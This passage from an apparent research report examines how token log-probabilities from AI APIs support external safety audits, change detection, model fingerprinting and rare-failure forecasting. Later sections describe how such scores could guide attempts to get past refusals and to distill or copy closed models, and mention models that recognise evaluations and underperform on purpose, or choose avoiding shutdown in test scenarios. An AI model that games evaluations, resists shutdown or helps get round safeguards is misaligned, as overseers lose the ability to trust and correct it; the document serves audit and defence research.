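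A provider could also try to hide a change by recognising the prompt "x" and returning stored logprobs. Storing answers to every possible prompt would take too much memory, so an auditor could use longer or more varied prompts, though these would cost more.

### Detecting changes without logprobs

Most APIs return no logprobs, but an outsider can still detect small changes in a model by choosing prompts carefully. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the first token of the answer and the ability to set the temperature at or near 0.

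The method uses border inputs, which are prompts after which two or more tokens tie for most likely. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update raises the logit of one by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, and an auditor would need more than 150,000 samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, the logit gap is scaled to 0.01/0.001 = 10 and the probability rises to 0.99995, so the model goes from producing each token half the time to producing the same one almost every time.

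The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches 0, almost any small change to the weights becomes increasingly easy to detect at a border input, but nearly impossible to detect at a prompt with a single most likely token.

Exact ties between logits arise almost entirely from rounding. In the BF16 format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two slightly different logits can round to the same value. Random variation between calls can also swap two tokens that are nearly tied. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor has to repeat the search for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other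 prompt to work for another.

The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. For each later check, they sample five border inputs three times each. If the two tokens are still equally likely, an input's three samples agree with probability 1/4, so all five inputs give unanimous answers only about once in 1,000 checks. If an update has broken the ties, unanimous answers become normal.

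On an extended version of TinyChange with nine open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, also run at temperature 0, reached 0.88 for $67. The $2.20 covers all 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 quoted for logprob tracking covers one, so the method costs about the same per request as logprob tracking.

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the model wrote wasn't visible.

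### Why an alarm may have another cause

Averaging many calls removes random variation but not a lasting shift in the logits. New chips, new software or compression can cause such a shift by changing how the computer rounds numbers. The average can also shift when a provider changes how it distributes requests among machines. Suppose a token has a logprob of −0.50 on one type of machine and −0.60 on another. If the share of requests going to the first type falls from 80% to 20%, the average logprob moves from −0.52 to −0.58, even though the machines and the model are the same.

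Two sets of incidents from 2025 show that such changes can matter to users. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. They also cite three occasions when xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider places before the user's text. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these and a faulty update for the third.

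A new system prompt can trigger an alarm because it changes the text the model continues. *Language Model Inversion* gives direct evidence that next-token probabilities carry information about earlier text. The researchers replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities at later positions with those for the original passage. The KL divergence fell towards zero with distance, but small differences remained even about 100 tokens later, mostly among unlikely tokens.

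They then trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the full list of next-token probabilities that followed it. For Llama-2 7B, the second model recovered 27% of test prompts exactly, with an average BLEU score of 59 on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the original text. For the chat version, the figures were 23% and 58. Reconstruction was poor until the second model had almost the entire list, so 20 logprobs from one position would reveal little. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improves on these results by using probabilities from several positions in the answer. A short list of logprobs can show that something has changed, but usually won't reveal a new system prompt.

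Text-based tests have the same problem. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with themselves under six setups that varied the system prompt, the temperature and whether the request included retrieved documents. Model equality testing reported a difference in 29 of 30 comparisons, although the model was the same. In a separate experiment without such variations, it raised one false alarm in 16. The 29 alarms may have been correct by the test's own definition, since the distribution of answers had probably changed, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model itself was different.

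Fang and colleagues' own method uses obscure factual questions to which a model reliably gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. It flagged none of the same 30 comparisons and detected all 60 cases in which the researchers had substituted a different model. On six platforms that resell access to models, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. On one of them, 47.9% of the answers from a model advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 didn't match the reference, compared with 4.3% when the researchers retested the reference endpoint.

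This stability could be a drawback for a safety auditor. Retraining that changes what a model refuses may leave its memory of obscure facts largely intact, in which case the test would show no difference. A pass from model equality testing is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used this method on unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that a reseller is providing the advertised model.

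### Can a change be attributed to safety training?

An auditor has to measure refusals directly, because a shift in the logprobs after "x" doesn't show whether a model has become more or less likely to refuse. Hu, Huang and colleagues provide evidence that first-token probabilities can track a decline in refusals. They fine-tuned three open models on a mixture of harmful answers and ordinary conversation summaries. During training, they recorded the most likely first token of the response to each of a set of harmful requests.

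Before fine-tuning, the most likely token was "I" for every request in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" replaced it for almost every request after 10 to 15 training steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and after 20 to 25 in Llama-2-7B. The gap between the logits of "I" and "Sure" began to shrink around when the models began to answer more harmful requests. In the main experiments, similar fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 4% to 98%, counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer.

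Two further results suggest that the shift reflects the model's tendency to comply. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a single harmful example reduced the logit gap sharply, while a single harmless example had little effect. The logit of "Sure" also rose even when every harmful answer in the training data began with "I can help with this", so the model wasn't just copying the opening word. An auditor who counted every "I" as a refusal could still misjudge such a model.

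An auditor could apply this to a closed model by recording refusal margins for a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. If the margins fell on the harmful requests but stayed the same on the harmless ones, the change would be specific to refusals, though it might still come from a new system prompt telling the model to be more accommodating. A changed image would show that the company had altered the output layer, which a new prompt can't do. If the image stayed the same, the company could still have retrained only the earlier layers.

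Logprobs can therefore show that a model's tendency to refuse has changed, but attributing the change to safety training usually requires information from the provider. The evidence from GradShield also comes from an extreme case, in which researchers deliberately trained open models on harmful answers. A commercial update may combine safety training with many other improvements, and it may change the content of answers more than their opening words, as safe-completion training does.

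### Tracing which model another descends from

An outsider can trace a model's descent only through a feature that survives retraining, a method researchers call lineage fingerprinting. A developer might use it to show that a competitor built a product on its model, or an auditor might use it to check whether a new service is a modified version of a well-studied open model.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ZeroPrint, a method that requires only text. It starts with code-completion prompts and replaces some of the words with similar ones. A separate model converts the prompts and answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The fingerprint is an estimate of how changes in the prompt's meaning affect the answer's meaning. If two models' fingerprints are similar enough, ZeroPrint classifies one as a descendant of the other.

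The researchers tested ZeroPrint on a benchmark of 149 versions of open models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones. With 200 queries per model, it had an AUROC of 0.720. When they set the threshold so that only 1% of unrelated pairs matched, it found 36.6% of the true descendants. Four earlier methods for models behind an API found between 22.7% and 32.9%, while a method with access to the models' internals found 63.4%.

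A false-match rate of 1% can still be too high for a broad search. If an auditor compared an unknown model with its true parent and 99 unrelated models, ZeroPrint would produce on average about one false match and 0.37 true ones, so most of its matches would be wrong. A match is more informative if the auditor already has another reason to suspect that parent.

Recognising a known model is easier than finding its descendants. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distributions of one-token answers from 165 commercially hosted models, using questions in four languages. With about 120 queries, its equal error rate was 10.6%, meaning it wrongly rejected 10.6% of true matches and wrongly accepted the same share of false ones. With the full set of questions, the rate fell to 7.3%. *TokenPrint* (2026) builds fingerprints from ranked lists of likely tokens, but some of these lists come from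 the model's intermediate layers, which outsiders can't see in a closed model.

Output signatures such as the image and the ellipse are poorly suited to tracing a model's descent, because retraining can change them. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes an even more sensitive signature, based on the order in which a model ranks its tokens, which changes completely with any change to the weights. It can help confirm that an output came from one exact version of a model, but a mismatch could mean either a lightly retrained descendant or an unrelated model. The paper also points out that, although the ellipse study showed that recovering the ellipse's parameters is hard, someone might be able to fake a matching output without them. The same question remains open for rankings.

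Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the image to catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, but they acknowledge that the company could exploit this sensitivity and avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly.

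## What do token probabilities add to an external safety audit?

An external auditor may test a model with a few thousand requests before its users send it billions. Token probabilities add most when a failure is too rare to show up in a test of that size. But most methods that use them this way need target scoring or the model's weights, and ordinary closed APIs offer neither.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

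Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous instructions each time it answers a request. The chance that it does so at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is 63% for a million requests but only 0.1% for a test of 1,000. An auditor running the smaller test would almost certainly see no dangerous answers. From 1,000 safe answers, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures per million requests.

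In practice, some requests are much riskier than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore give each request its own elicitation probability, the probability that this request produces a specified unwanted output. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one unwanted output is:

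1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests each have a 1% elicitation probability, and the rest each have a probability of one in ten million. The formula gives a 9.7% chance that at least one request elicits the unwanted output, and nearly all of that comes from the ten risky requests. A random test of 100 requests would miss all ten about 90% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to know how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of requests.

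### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 requests and extrapolate the trend in the largest probabilities. Let p be the largest elicitation probability expected among n requests. The method assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the largest probability is about 10⁻⁹ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has gone from −9 to −6, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds. The method then predicts 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) for 10,000 requests, about 0.2% for 100,000 and 1.7% for a million. To estimate the trend, the researchers convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations, predicts such a line for many kinds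 of data, but not for all.

The main tests used 100,000 model-written requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The tests measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would answer with one fixed sentence of instructions. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, was off by a factor of about 250.

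The errors vary widely around that average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts based on 900 requests were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten of the true value for 90,000 requests. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error.

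The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would cover six, and nobody has checked the method over that range. It also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, which fails if attackers change their wording after seeing what works.

These main tests need target scoring, because the researchers supplied the sentence and asked for its probability. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested their own company's models. The results therefore show that the method works on closed models, but not that an outsider could use it. The probability of one fixed sentence also excludes every other wording of the same instructions, so it can be far below the probability of a harmful answer in general.

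One of the two variants that need less access uses only the text of the answers. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million in total, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but this test was easier because it left out probabilities too small to show up in a few hundred samples.

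The other variant gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice. On questions where no test prompt raised that probability above 0.5, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. An outsider could run this test through any API that returns top-k logprobs, because the list would normally include both answer letters. But as Epifantsev and colleagues found with hazardous questions, asking a model to pick a letter can change its behaviour.

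### Estimating the chance of any harmful answer

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a request, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. They first sampled answers from five open models, 10,000 for each of 313 harmful requests. A separate model, trained as a judge, classified each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

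| Model | Single most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to errors by the judge, so measuring very rare failures requires a judge whose errors are even rarer. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The 17.9% result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge erred less often than this, at least on that model's answers, because an error rate of one in 50,000 would be enough on its own to produce that figure.

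To avoid drawing 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the fact that it gives harmful answers too often. Writing P(x) for the original model's probability of an answer x, Q(x) for the copy's, and h(x) for the judge's verdict (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the estimate from k answers is:

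(1/k) × [h(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)P(xₖ)/Q(xₖ)]

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy does so once in five. If the correction P(x)/Q(x) is the same for every harmful answer, it is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. If the auditor had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

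The researchers make the copy by adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They also blend the copy's probabilities with the original model's, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. This keeps the two models similar, which matters because the estimate becomes unreliable if the copy rarely produces the harmful answers that the original would give. With a well-chosen copy, the estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

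This method requires target scoring, to get P(x) for answers the copy wrote, and the model's weights, to make the copy. Angell and colleagues suggest that later versions might not need the weights if the auditor can supply the start of an answer and see the probabilities of the tokens that follow. They tested the method only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

They also found that rewording a request can change its risk enormously. The estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it rose to 28% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks for the same thing in different words. An auditor with a limited budget may learn more by testing many wordings than by measuring one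 very accurately.

With only top-k logprobs, an external auditor can estimate part of the probability of a harmful answer. The logprobs used to calculate the refusal margin show how likely the model is to start an answer compliantly. If the API also lets users supply the start of an answer, the auditor can sample what follows a compliant opening. If the opening has a probability of 0.01% and half of the continuations are harmful, the probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.005%. This calculation leaves out harmful answers that start in other ways, and researchers haven't tested it on a closed model.

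### Is text-only access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give five reasons why auditors need more than a model's outputs:

1. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a jailbreak (an input that gets around safety training) or a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour).
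2. Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it.
3. Results depend on the tests the auditor happens to choose. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.
4. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often wrong, and a model's own account of its decision may not match how it made that decision.
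5. Finding a failure doesn't show what caused it, so the developer may fix only the examples that the auditor reported.

Access to a model's internals makes stronger tests possible. Auditors can search for inputs that cause failures by using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether a harmful ability is still there, or study its activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Text-only tests can support a "no" only by adding examples in which it doesn't. It would be much stronger evidence if the user's politics couldn't be read from the model's activations at all.

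Logprobs help with only the first of these five problems. Each request returns more information, but the auditor still has to choose the requests. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, access to output probabilities adds just one method to those available with text alone, which is using the probabilities to guide a search for failures. Their argument therefore mainly supports access to weights, activations and internal documents.

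One can accept all five points and still think text-only audits are worth doing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, partly because it shows how the system would behave in use. In mathbabe's blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor rejects the Casper paper's list of limitations as the view of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, however, states that rigorous safety evaluations should include white-box techniques. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, but it also helped write the Casper paper, so this isn't independent support.

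Better text-only methods can narrow the gap. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model saw a given dataset in training, a question that researchers usually study with logprobs. The method prompts the model for the next word of a document twice, once with only the preceding text and once with similar documents added before it. The extra documents tend to improve the prediction if the text is new to the model and worsen it if the model has memorised the text. The method counts how often they turn a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse.

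On 11 open models, this text-only method separated datasets the models had seen from those they hadn't with an AUROC of 0.952. The best of four logprob methods scored 0.961, and the other three scored between 0.585 and 0.759. With false alarms on 5% of the unseen datasets, the text-only method caught 89.3% of the seen ones and the best logprob method caught 69.8%.

The results on commercial services were much weaker. Lau and colleagues judged the test unreliable on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document. The expected next word came up at only about 1% of positions. The test showed no clear separation on Kimi-k2.6 or two DeepSeek models either. The method also requires an API that lets users write the start of the answer, and some providers have withdrawn that option for newer models. These trials included no logprob method,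 so they don't show whether logprobs would have worked better.

Choosing requests carefully can also save a lot of money. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measure how much less accurately a system ranks cases from one social group than from another. They train two stand-in models that match all the system's answers so far, one with the largest possible accuracy gap between the groups and one with the smallest. They then send the system the requests on which the two models disagree most.

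The method needed 144 requests to estimate the gap to within 0.02 on a deliberately biased hate-speech classifier, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. On GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, it needed 340 requests, compared with 1,748. The actual gap on GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The method also needs a numerical score for each case, which not every system provides.

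Both studies measure patterns spread over hundreds of answers, so an auditor without logprobs can compensate by combining many small pieces of evidence. A failure that happens once in a million answers provides almost no evidence to combine, and choosing requests carefully helps only if the auditor has some idea of where to look. The case for token probabilities is therefore much stronger for rare failures than for averages.

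### What rules and proposals say about access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules, including by requesting access to models, were due to start on 2 August 2026. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, reports that companies that sign the code must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

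How much those evaluators can see depends on the meaning of "appropriate". The glossary of the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Under the glossary, evaluations should also be as accurate as scientifically possible in their setting, and using large enough samples can be one way to show this. An auditor could argue that logprobs are necessary when no affordable sample would be large enough, but the definition doesn't settle whether they are.

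Charnock and colleagues interpret the three standards as three levels of access. They regard text-only access as best practice and the minimum the code requires. This level includes versions of the model without safety training and a way to switch off filters. The next level, the state of the art, adds logprobs, fine-tuning and the filters' responses. Full access to activations and gradients would go beyond the state of the art. Under this interpretation, which is not a ruling by the Commission, a company could refuse to provide logprobs and still meet the minimum.

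Charnock and colleagues argue that logprobs let auditors get precise results from fewer samples, which matters when time is short. They report that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the code, but that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Logprobs can save time on sampling, but auditors still need time to design tests and interpret the results. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that an evaluator could use logprobs to work out a model's hidden dimension. They think companies could provide this level of access today.

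Other proposals describe access more generally. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares text-only evaluation to doing biology without a microscope and calls for giving external assessors wider access. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations that Charnock and colleagues discuss, requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. Under wording like that, an auditor who wants logprobs has to explain which question can't be answered without them.

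### What the probabilities can't establish

A logprob describes one token after one particular text, but an AI agent can do harm through a long series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. A 1% chance of a harmful mistake at each of 50 steps would mean a 39% chance of at least one mistake if the steps were independent, but they aren't, because each action changes what the agent sees next. To estimate the risk of a whole task, an auditor has to run it many times or simulate how the tools and users would respond.

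*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* shows what probabilities can add to an audit of a single step. The researchers gave open models 450 tasks, each ending in one decision, and used target scoring to measure support for the correct action. They then inserted a statement in favour of a different action. This lowered the correct action's score by 2.08 when the statement was labelled trusted and by 1.10 when it was labelled untrusted, so the untrusted label weakened the statement's effect but didn't remove it. The researchers caution that their rates come from a stress test and don't show how often such errors happen in real use.

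Probabilities also don't reveal a model's intentions. If a model gives a harmful action a probability of 0.001, it may have learned to avoid that kind of harm, or it may have recognised the test. The EU code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing worse on it. A model that does this could produce reassuring logprobs for every test request. Fine-tuning might bring out a hidden ability, and the model's activations might show that it can tell tests from real use, but both methods require deeper access.

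Filters outside the model change the risk to users without changing the logprobs. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions and a filter stops 99% of them. The risk to the user is then one in 100 million, but the logprobs show only the model's one in a million, so the auditor has to test the filter separately. The filter may also stop a smaller share of the unusual answers that make up the rare failures, because its developers will have seen few examples of them.

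### Can an auditor trust the numbers?

The provider calculates the logprobs, and the auditor sees only what the provider sends back. The provider could round the values, add noise or replace them. It could also make a mistake, such as reporting values from before a setting was applied when the auditor expected values from after.

An auditor can check the reported probabilities of common tokens by sampling. If the API reports a probability of 20% for "Sure" as the first token, about 80 of 400 answers should start with it, give or take 8. But checking a reported probability of one in a million to within 20% would take about 25 million answers. Logprobs are most useful for such rare tokens, because they spare the auditor that much sampling, but these values are also the hardest to verify. Accurate values for common tokens are some reassurance, but a provider could report those correctly and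 still alter the rare ones.

The provider might also recognise the audit and treat it differently. Casper and colleagues warn that developers can adjust a model's answers to known tests, and Lau and colleagues note that a provider could disrupt their method by altering outputs, though neither group reports observing this. Audit requests are often easy to recognise because many come from public benchmarks. Thousands of requests about one chemical weapon from a single account would also look like misuse, and the provider might block the account.

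Auditors therefore face a tradeoff between deep access and unannounced testing. They usually have to identify themselves and make an arrangement with the provider to get target scoring or weights, but they have to use ordinary accounts, which reveal much less, to see what ordinary customers get. An auditor can use both routes and send some of the same requests through each. If both return logprobs, logprob tracking can test whether the two models match. This would also help with a problem Charnock and colleagues mention, that a company may change a model after evaluators have tested it.

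Some information still has to come from the company. When METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. This confirmation is useful, but an outsider can't check it without seeing the internal results. Gated access with technical safeguards, such as secure hardware, could let an auditor verify more.

### The least access each question needs

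Top-k logprobs are the minimum access needed for only two of the questions below. Several others can be answered from text alone, if the auditor can collect enough samples, and the rest require help from the provider.

| Audit question | Least access that answers it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the service refuse a set of test requests? | Text | Mixes the model's refusals with blocks by filters |
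| Has the model behind the API changed? | Text, with the temperature near 0 | Doesn't show the cause |
| Which refused requests came closest to getting an answer? | Top-k logprobs | Not yet validated on a closed model |
| How likely is the model to pick a harmful option from a short list? | Top-k logprobs | The format can change the model's behaviour |
| How likely is one exact harmful text? | Target scoring | Misses other wordings |
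| How likely is any harmful answer to a given request? | Text if 10,000 or more samples are affordable, otherwise weights | Depends on a very accurate judge |
| Did the model or a filter block a request? | Text, with a way to switch off the filters | Needs the provider's cooperation |
| Does an agent cause harm during a long task? | Text and tools, over many complete runs | Rare failures need a very large number of runs |
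| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning or access to activations | Finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there |
| Did the company follow its own safety procedures? | Internal documents and staff | The company may choose what to show |

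## How much do they help someone trying to defeat or copy the model?

Someone might use logprobs to get answers that a closed model normally refuses to give, or to train a competing model. Logprobs make the model riskier only if they allow harm that its text alone, or another model, wouldn't have allowed. This marginal risk can be small even when logprobs are informative, because the person may have easy substitutes or run into other defences.

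### What a score adds to a refusal

Logprobs show how likely the model was to start complying with a request, even when it refused. Suppose one request has a 0.1% chance of a compliant opening and another has a 0.2% chance. From text alone, it would take about 12,000 responses to each request to tell reliably which chance is higher. With logprobs, one or a few calls for each are usually enough, because the two logprobs differ by 0.69. Published work has found a graded score useful for automated attempts to get past refusals.

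But the score mainly describes the opening, and the harm is in the rest of the response. It can also rank requests wrongly, as Habibi and colleagues' test showed. And if a compliant opening has a probability of 0.2%, the model will produce one about once in 500 responses, whether or not the user can see that number. Logprobs therefore remove most of the sampling needed to compare requests, but little of the sampling needed to get an unlikely answer.

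### Can the same information come from elsewhere?

Without logprobs, a user can still estimate probabilities by sampling, but rare outputs need many more samples. The number of calls that logprobs save depends on the task. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering a model's full list of probabilities takes about 800,000 calls without logprobs and 20,000 with them, a ratio of 40. Carlini and colleagues' more efficient methods narrowed the ratio to about 15. Both comparisons assume that the user can set logit biases, and neither measures refusals.

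An attacker could instead study an open-weight model, since anyone who runs one can read all its logits. These may be a poor guide to a closed model, because models differ in what they refuse and how they word refusals. An open model may also provide the harmful answer itself, in which case the closed model's refusal prevents little. Exposed logprobs therefore matter most on models that can do dangerous things no open model can.

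### Do other defences reduce the value of the score?

Filters that screen requests and answers make logprobs less useful to an attacker, because the filters' decisions don't appear in the model's logprobs. A filter may block a request or its answer even when the model's refusal margin is low.

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that stronger safeguards can deter even a well-funded company from copying a model, but can also lead it to target other models instead. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up after safeguards made the attempts less productive. Its employees then switched to an older Anthropic model and another US company's model, which they judged to be less protected. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and it concerns copying rather than individual refusals.

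Account monitoring and rate limits, by contrast, depend on the number of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that a single prompt may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a recognisable pattern. Logprobs weaken these defences by providing the same information in fewer requests. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the comparison between 0.1% and 0.2% would take 24 days by sampling, but only a few calls with logprobs. Per-account limits are also easy to get around with enough accounts. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

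### Does newer safety training change the answer?

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, probably makes logprobs less useful for getting past refusals, because the opening of a response reveals less about how much detail will follow. The text of a partial answer also shows how much detail the model gave, so logprobs add less to it than they would to a flat refusal. Hidden reasoning also makes a single logprob less informative, as explained earlier.

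These are inferences from how the systems work, and there is no direct evidence on current closed models. The studies of refusal scores described earlier used open models without a provider's filters and monitoring, so they can't show how much logprobs would help an attacker against a closed model. A proper test would give two equally skilled teams the same commercial model with its filters on, but show logprobs to only one team. Researchers could then compare how many harmful answers each team got for the same money and how many of its accounts the provider blocked.

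The case for concern is strongest for a highly capable model that refuses flatly, has weak filters and relies on request limits. It is much weaker for a model with good filters, or one whose abilities are already available in open models.

### Why probabilities teach a copy more than text

Copying a model usually means distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from its probabilities. As *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) points out, text doesn't show how confident the teacher was or which other tokens were likely.

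The teacher in this table is the model from the three-token example at the beginning. The table shows the target probabilities that each kind of training material gives the student.

| Training material | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "That" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written answer that opens with "Sorry" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full distribution | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Top-2 probabilities, with the missing token treated as zero | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

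About two-thirds of the written answers will open with "Sorry", so on average they give the right probabilities. But the student needs about 90 answers to the same request to estimate that share with a standard error of five percentage points, while a single example with the full distribution gives it exactly. Training on distributions usually means minimising the KL divergence between teacher and student, averaged over all positions in the text, as in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026).

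A student model learns less from top-k lists because they leave out the unlikely tokens. If the developer treats the missing probabilities as zero, the student learns that those tokens never occur and becomes overconfident about the listed ones. In the table, the student divides the missing 0.090 between "Sorry" and "Sure" in proportion to their probabilities.

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 300-million-parameter student models trained on web text, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Students that learned from only the teacher's top five probabilities predicted text worse than students that had no teacher. When the missing probability was assigned to the token that actually came next in the text, the top five probabilities gave 44% of the improvement that full distributions gave, the top 20 gave 73% and the top 100 gave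 97%.

Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, likewise found that the probabilities of the top 100 tokens were nearly as good as the full distribution for training a model of about 3.2 billion parameters to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's interface allows only 20.

These percentages don't show how much logprobs would help a competitor. Anshumann and colleagues compared distillation with training on ordinary web text, but a competitor without logprobs would train on the teacher's own answers, which may work better than web text. Distillation's advantage can also shrink with more data. When they trained the small student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, its average prediction error was the same with and without a teacher, although the teacher still raised its average score on other tests from 45.0 to 46.2. A competitor whose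 model splits text into different tokens would also have to convert the probabilities before using them, a step that training on text doesn't require.

Sampling can replace the missing probabilities. Anshumann and colleagues found that an average of about 12 different tokens, drawn at random from the teacher's distribution at each position, worked as well as the full distribution. Through an API, however, drawing that many different tokens for one position takes many requests, while a single ordinary request returns a whole answer.

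Recovering full distributions is also impractical at scale. Even after someone has worked out a model's image, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each further distribution takes about 800 calls. A 500-token answer has one distribution per token, so recovering them all would take about 400,000 calls. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges, which would cover fewer than 400 such answers. A competitor using logprobs would probably use only the top-k list that comes with the text.

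### What laboratories and governments said in 2026

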